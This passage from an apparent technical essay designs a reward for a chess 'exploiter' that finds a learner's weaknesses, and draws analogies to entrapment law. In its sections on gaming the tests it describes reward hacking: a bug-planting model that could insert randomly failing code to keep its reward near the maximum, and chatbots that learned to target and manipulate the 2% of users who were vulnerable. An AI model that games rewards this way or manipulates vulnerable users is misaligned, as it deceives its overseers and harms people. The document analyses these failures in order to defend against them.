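Without the gate, the setter could earn the maximum reward by writing a problem with a wrong reference answer, which the solver would never match. For integrals, the researchers checked each answer with algebra software. The setter first learned to write valid problems, whose share rose from 30.6% to 65.2% in the first 50 training steps, while the problems became slightly easier. It then learned to write harder ones, and the solver's success rate on valid problems fell from 42.0% to 17.6% over the next 150 steps.

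The permission test works well as a gate because a forbidden insult should get no reward, however many errors it causes. Most of the other tests produce noisy estimates, and a gate would turn small differences in those estimates into the difference between full reward and none. Suppose the designer rewards only errors that the frozen copy makes at least 25% of the time. With 20 replays, a weakness with a true rate of 30% would fail this gate almost a quarter of the time. Among weaknesses that pass, the exploiter would also have no reason to prefer one with a rate of 60% to one with a rate of 26%.

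Multiplying many weights together causes a different problem, because an error that scores 0.7 on each of six tests would earn only 0.12. It makes more sense to multiply by the weight for what caused the error and to add the weights for how useful the error is to know about.

### An illustrative reward

The exploiter's reward for a match could be

Σ gate × kept share × (0.5 × frequency + 0.25 × recurrence + 0.25 × skill gap) − c × habit change − λ × departure from human play

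The sum covers every flagged error, and its terms have these meanings:

- *Gate* is 1 if the exploiter used only permitted tactics in the game up to that point, and 0 otherwise.
- *Kept share* is the frozen copy's error rate in the neutral state divided by the learner's error rate under the recorded conditions, up to a maximum of 1.
- *Frequency* is the share of normal games in which this kind of position arises, divided by 5%, up to a maximum of 1.
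- *Recurrence* is the error rate in the panel's games divided by the frozen copy's neutral error rate, up to a maximum of 1.
- *Skill gap* is the share of the frozen copy's neutral errors that the stronger player would avoid.
- *Habit change* is the rise in the learner's error rate on the probes minus the rise in the control copy's, in percentage points.
- *Departure from human play* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the anchor policy.

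Multiplying errors by the kept share removes the reward for alteration. The exploiter that rushes its learner in rook endings draws 0.48 errors per game, but it has doubled the usual error rate there, so the kept share is 0.5 and the errors count as 0.24. An exploiter that reached the ending just as often without rushing the learner would get the same reward.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) describes this idea in general terms. The designer marks part of the environment as "delicate", meaning the agent should not use it to reach its goal. The agent's objective then counts only the effects of its actions along permitted causal paths, with other variables held at their natural values. Here the permitted path runs through the position on the board, and the learner's time, mood and habits are delicate. An agent trained this way has no incentive to exhaust the learner,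 but it may still do so as a side effect.

The habit term can be negative, which gives the exploiter a bonus when the learner improves more than the control copy. Counting only increases would penalize harmless exploiters for chance differences. If the measurement has a standard error of 4 points, an exploiter with no effect would lose an average of 1.6 points' worth of reward.

*Teaching LLMs to Generate Challenging MILP Instances via Solver Feedback* (Singla, Pareek and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward with a similar structure for a language model that writes optimisation problems, such as choosing which warehouses to open. The reward multiplies a validity gate by a weighted sum of difficulty (70%), closeness to the requested size (15%) and variety (15%). The gate excludes several kinds of "false hardness", such as badly scaled numbers, and the size term discourages the model from making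 problems hard just by making them bigger. *J-Zero* (2026) also rewards a problem-setter for a mixture of difficulty, diversity and validity. Neither system involves a tired or angry learner, so their results provide little evidence about the kept share or the habit term.

### The four cases

These are the four invented cases from the start, with the results each test would probably give:

| | Rook ending | Needlessly promoted knights | Knight fork missed with 15 seconds left | Early queen raid taught over thirty games |
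|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted by the sample list? | Yes | Unclear | Yes, in practice games | No |
| Common in normal play? | In 4% of games | Almost never | The fork is, the time shortage may not be | The chance to raid is, the habit was not |
| Does a rested learner still err? | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Yes, but its frozen copy rarely does |
| Does it recur against the panel? | Yes | No | Only against opponents who also rush it | Yes, if the panel plays after the match |
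| Would a stronger player avoid it? | Usually | Sometimes | Usually | Usually |
| Did the learner's habits change? | No | No | No | Yes |
| Kind of error | Exposed weakness | Exposed weakness | Manufactured mistake | Manufactured mistake |
| Useful to a coach? | Yes | Hardly | Only for practice under time pressure | No |
| Useful against attackers? | Yes | Yes | If attackers can rush the learner | If the learner keeps learning from strangers |

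All the tests give the same result only for the rook ending. For the promoted knights, the neutral replay gives a different result from the normal-play and panel tests. The queen raid looks like a real weakness when a rested learner replays it, when the panel tries it and when a stronger player avoids it. Only the frozen copy, the probes and the list of permitted tactics show that something is wrong.

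Some invented measurements show what the reward would pay for each error, before the deductions for changed habits and unusual play:

| | Kept share | Frequency | Recurrence | Skill gap | Pay per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rook ending | 1.00 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Promoted knights | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Knight fork | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| Queen raid, if the gate misses it | 0.11 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.09 |

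The weights suit a coach. A designer who expects attackers would set the frequency and recurrence weights to zero, and would set the kept share to 1 for any pressure that an attacker could apply. The gate would then ask whether an outsider could carry out the attack, not whether the learner had agreed to it. (The learner or its owner still has to permit the test itself.)

The frozen copy matters most for the queen raid. If the designer used a rested version of the trained learner instead, the kept share would be about 1. With the other terms unchanged, the exploiter would earn about 0.83 points per error, or about 15 points for eighteen errors. If it had raised the learner's error rate on the probes by 16 percentage points, c would have to exceed about 0.93 per percentage point for the lesson to reduce the exploiter's total reward.

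### How an exploiter could game the tests

Once the tests determine the exploiter's pay, training will favour any behaviour that scores well on them, including behaviour the designer didn't want. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, considered how far this could go. They trained one language model both to plant bugs in software and to repair them. Planting a bug earns −1 if it fails a set of validity checks and −0.8 if the repair attempts all succeed or all fail. Otherwise, it earns

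1 − 1.8 × the share of attempts that succeed

A bug that the model repairs in one of eight attempts earns a reward of 0.775, close to the maximum. Wei and colleagues point out that a capable bug-planter could insert code that fails at random with exactly the right probability, then scramble the program so nobody could find the bug. The reward would stay near its maximum while the repairer learned nothing. They present this as a theoretical strategy, not something their model did. A chess exploiter can't rewrite the game, but it could use the same loophole by choosing positions so complicated that the learner's success was mostly luck. The skill gap reduces the reward for such positions because the stronger player would fail there too.

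Wei and colleagues also describe a "tunnel-vision" strategy, in which the problem-setter endlessly adjusts the difficulty of one narrow kind of task. Similarly, a chess exploiter could steer every game into the same rook ending and earn 0.79 each time. To discourage this, the designer could give full reward for the first error of a kind, half for the second, a third for the third, and so on. Thirty repetitions would then earn about as much as four different errors. But rewarding variety can make problems easier. When Singla and colleagues removed the variety term from one model's reward and gave its weight to difficulty, the model wrote problems that were harder but more alike.

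*Held-out panels* guard against exploiters that tailor their play to the panel. If the same five opponents always decide the recurrence score, the exploiter can look for errors that happen to recur against those five. The designer should change the panel often and keep another panel whose results never affect the reward. Singla and colleagues found a related problem with a model whose reward came from one solver, HiGHS, and measured difficulty before the solver had tightened its first estimate. Two other solvers solved between a third and more than half of the resulting problems without any search, while HiGHS did so for at most 6%. The model also used a different prompt from the main one, so the reward may not fully explain the result. Such problems are falsely hard for a benchmark, but they could be useful to the developers of HiGHS, just as an exploiter's task is to find weaknesses peculiar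 to one learner.

*Random audits* are meant to catch forbidden tactics that the routine checks miss. If an audit catches a breach with probability a, and an uncaught breach gains the exploiter g points, the penalty must be more than g × (1 − a) / a for breaches to lose points on average. With a 10% chance of detection, the penalty must be more than nine times the gain. Cancelling the reward without a penalty would still leave the exploiter with an average gain of 0.9g. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this kind of cancellation. Programming solutions that passed their tests received zero reward if a judge model classified them as successful hacks.

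Audits should cover individual learners as well as averages. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on approval from simulated users. When only 2% of the users could be manipulated into approving of harmful advice, the chatbot learned to recognise and target them while behaving well with the others. An exploiter trained against many chess players could similarly insult only those who lose their temper. If they made up 2% of players, an audit of fifty random players would have a 36% chance of including none of them. Williams and colleagues also tried using judge models to remove bad conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but sometimes the chatbot learned subtler manipulation. A designer therefore needs some checks that never affect the reward.

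*Delaying part of the reward* discourages habits that appear only later. The designer could hold back half the exploiter's reward until the learner has played other people for a month and taken the probes again. But many training methods discount later rewards. If the exploiter's training discounts rewards by 1% per game, a reward given 100 games later is worth only 37% as much, and the deduction for a bad habit shrinks with it. The designer can avoid this by calculating the whole reward at the end of the month and giving it all at once, without a discount.

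Reporting steering and alteration separately reveals differences that the combined score hides. In the rook example, the exploiter that rushed the learner and the one that did not would receive the same reward for their errors. Separate reports would show an alteration term of 0.24 errors per game for the first exploiter and zero for the second, and a coach would probably choose the second.

An exploiter can also distort the comparison if the designer keeps updating the learner's "usual" thinking time from their games, because constant rushing will gradually become the neutral condition. The baseline should come from before the match or from games against other opponents. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) warns of a similar feedback loop in training with self-written problems, where the problem-setter can start reinforcing a misleading signal from the solver.

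### The errors a learner always makes

Wei and colleagues penalize bugs that no repair attempt fixes. This has the same drawback as giving unsolved tasks a regret of zero, because both rules discard a learner's worst weaknesses.

An independent check of validity avoids this. Lai and colleagues could keep problems that no attempt solved because algebra software had already confirmed the answers. These were 4.6% of the setter's output in the first round of training and 8.7% in the third. In chess, an engine can similarly confirm that a better move existed. For programming tasks with no successful solutions, *Beam Model Technical Report* describes judges that investigated whether the task was truly hard, unclear or broken.

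### Entrapment law

Courts have faced a similar question for nearly a century. In the United States, defendants can claim *entrapment* if the police induced them to commit a crime they were not already disposed to commit. Courts use two main tests. Under the *subjective test*, they consider whether the defendant was predisposed to commit the crime before the police approached. Under the *objective test*, the question is, in the words of *Clarifying Entrapment* (Allen, 1999), "Did the government's encouragement of crime exceed acceptable limits?" According to the textbook publisher Lumen Learning, federal courts and most states use the subjective test, while other states and the Model Penal Code use the objective one.

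The subjective test resembles the neutral replay, since both depend on what the person or program would have done without the intervention. The objective test resembles the list of forbidden tactics. An agent who goes too far fails it even if the defendant would have committed the crime anyway, just as an exploiter gets no reward for an error that follows a forbidden insult.

The closest parallel to the queen raid is the U.S. Supreme Court case *Jacobson v. United States* (1992). In 1984, Keith Jacobson ordered two magazines containing photographs of nude boys, which was then legal. Congress soon banned receiving sexual images of children by mail. From January 1985, two government agencies wrote to him, posing as five invented organisations and a pen pal. They sent questionnaires about his interests and letters that attacked censorship. After 26 months, they offered him illegal material and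 he ordered it. A jury convicted him, but the Supreme Court overturned the conviction 5–4.

The majority accepted that Jacobson was predisposed to break the law by the time he placed the order. But the prosecution had to prove that he was predisposed before the government first approached him, and not because of its letters. His earlier legal purchase was weak evidence because it showed at most a general inclination. If he had promptly accepted a simple offer at the start, his entrapment defence would probably have failed.

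Justice O'Connor argued in dissent that the court should assess predisposition as of when the government first suggested the crime, not when it first made contact. Jacobson had received two offers and accepted both. She worried that defendants would now claim any earlier contact had created their predisposition.

The same disagreement applies to when a designer should save the frozen copy. On the dissent's view, a copy saved after thirty games of queen raids, just before the exploiter first punishes one, would be early enough. The majority's date is better for training because the designer wants to know what the whole match changed.

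In West Virginia entrapment cases, a defendant must first offer some competent evidence that the government induced the crime, and the prosecution must then prove predisposition beyond a reasonable doubt (West Virginia Judiciary, 2023). A designer could put a similar burden of proof on the exploiter by basing its reward on the lowest plausible error rate instead of the best estimate. If the frozen copy errs in 6 of 20 neutral replays, the best estimate is 30%, but the lower limit at 95% confidence is about 14%. With 60 errors in 200 replays, the lower limit rises to about 25%. A coach might accept this strict standard, while someone defending a payment program might prefer to investigate every doubtful case.

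After *Jacobson*, courts also disagreed about "readiness". *Ready?*, a law review article, explains that some courts require proof that the defendant had the ability and resources to commit the crime, such that someone else would probably have induced it if the government had not. This is close to the normal-play test. The learner may be disposed to blunder against a board full of promoted knights, but no ordinary opponent would create that position.

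The comparison fails in several ways. A court decides once whether to punish a person, and can't rerun the past 26 months without the letters. A designer can replay a position hundreds of times and reward the opponent for one-seventh of an error. A defendant may also be to blame for choosing to commit a crime, while a chess blunder deserves no punishment. Finally, evidence of predisposition can harm a defendant. Colquitt (2004) reports that civil rights defenders tend to dislike the subjective test because it admits such volatile evidence. A learner's old games carry much less risk of prejudice.

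The outcomes of entrapment cases also don't show how often police cause crimes. Hodgen (2022) writes that claims under the traditional tests nearly always fail, and that many defendants with suitable cases never raise the defense. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Recent Entrapment Cases* calls the facts of *Jacobson* unusual.

### What the tests cost

Steps 4 to 6 of the training cycle need 80 short replays for each flagged error. An exploiter that trains for 100,000 games and draws one error per game would need 8 million of them. These are rough costs for each test:

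| Test | With an artificial learner | With a human learner |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden tactics | No extra games | Practical, with a short comprehension check |
| Normal play | About 1,500 ordinary games to measure a 4% frequency to within 1 point | Practical only with existing games or a database |
| Neutral state | 40 replays per error | Practical for a few dozen matched positions |
| Opponent panel | 20 replays per error | Slow, since 300 fresh games take more than seven weeks at forty a week |
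| Stronger player | 20 replays per error by the reference player | Practical, because the learner does not have to play |
| Changed habits | Thirty control games and two sets of probes | Practical in a study with about 25 people per group, but not for one pupil |

The designer can reuse the ordinary games for every kind of error, but has to repeat most of the other work as the exploiter finds new errors. Testing one error in twenty would cut the 8 million replays to 400,000. A model trained on the tested errors could then predict the reward for the rest. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) describes a similar saving in training models to write problems. Its method replaces repeated attempts by the solver with a *probe*, a small predictor that uses a model's internal state. Problems that the probe rates highly but that fail with the real solver become negative examples for the next probe.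 A chess designer would also need to keep testing a random sample of errors, because the exploiter would learn to find errors that the predictor overvalued.

The full cycle is impractical for a person, because thirty flagged errors would require 1,200 replays across the two conditions, or 20 hours at one minute each. A designer could instead train the exploiter against a model fitted to the player's earlier games and apply all the tests there. The player would then face only the finished exploiter, with the permission checks in force, and would complete a set of probes before and after the match. The fitted model may not learn the way the player does, so the designer should also test the player on 20 matched positions in each condition. This takes about 40 minutes, but the measured state effect would have a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so the test could detect only a large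 effect.
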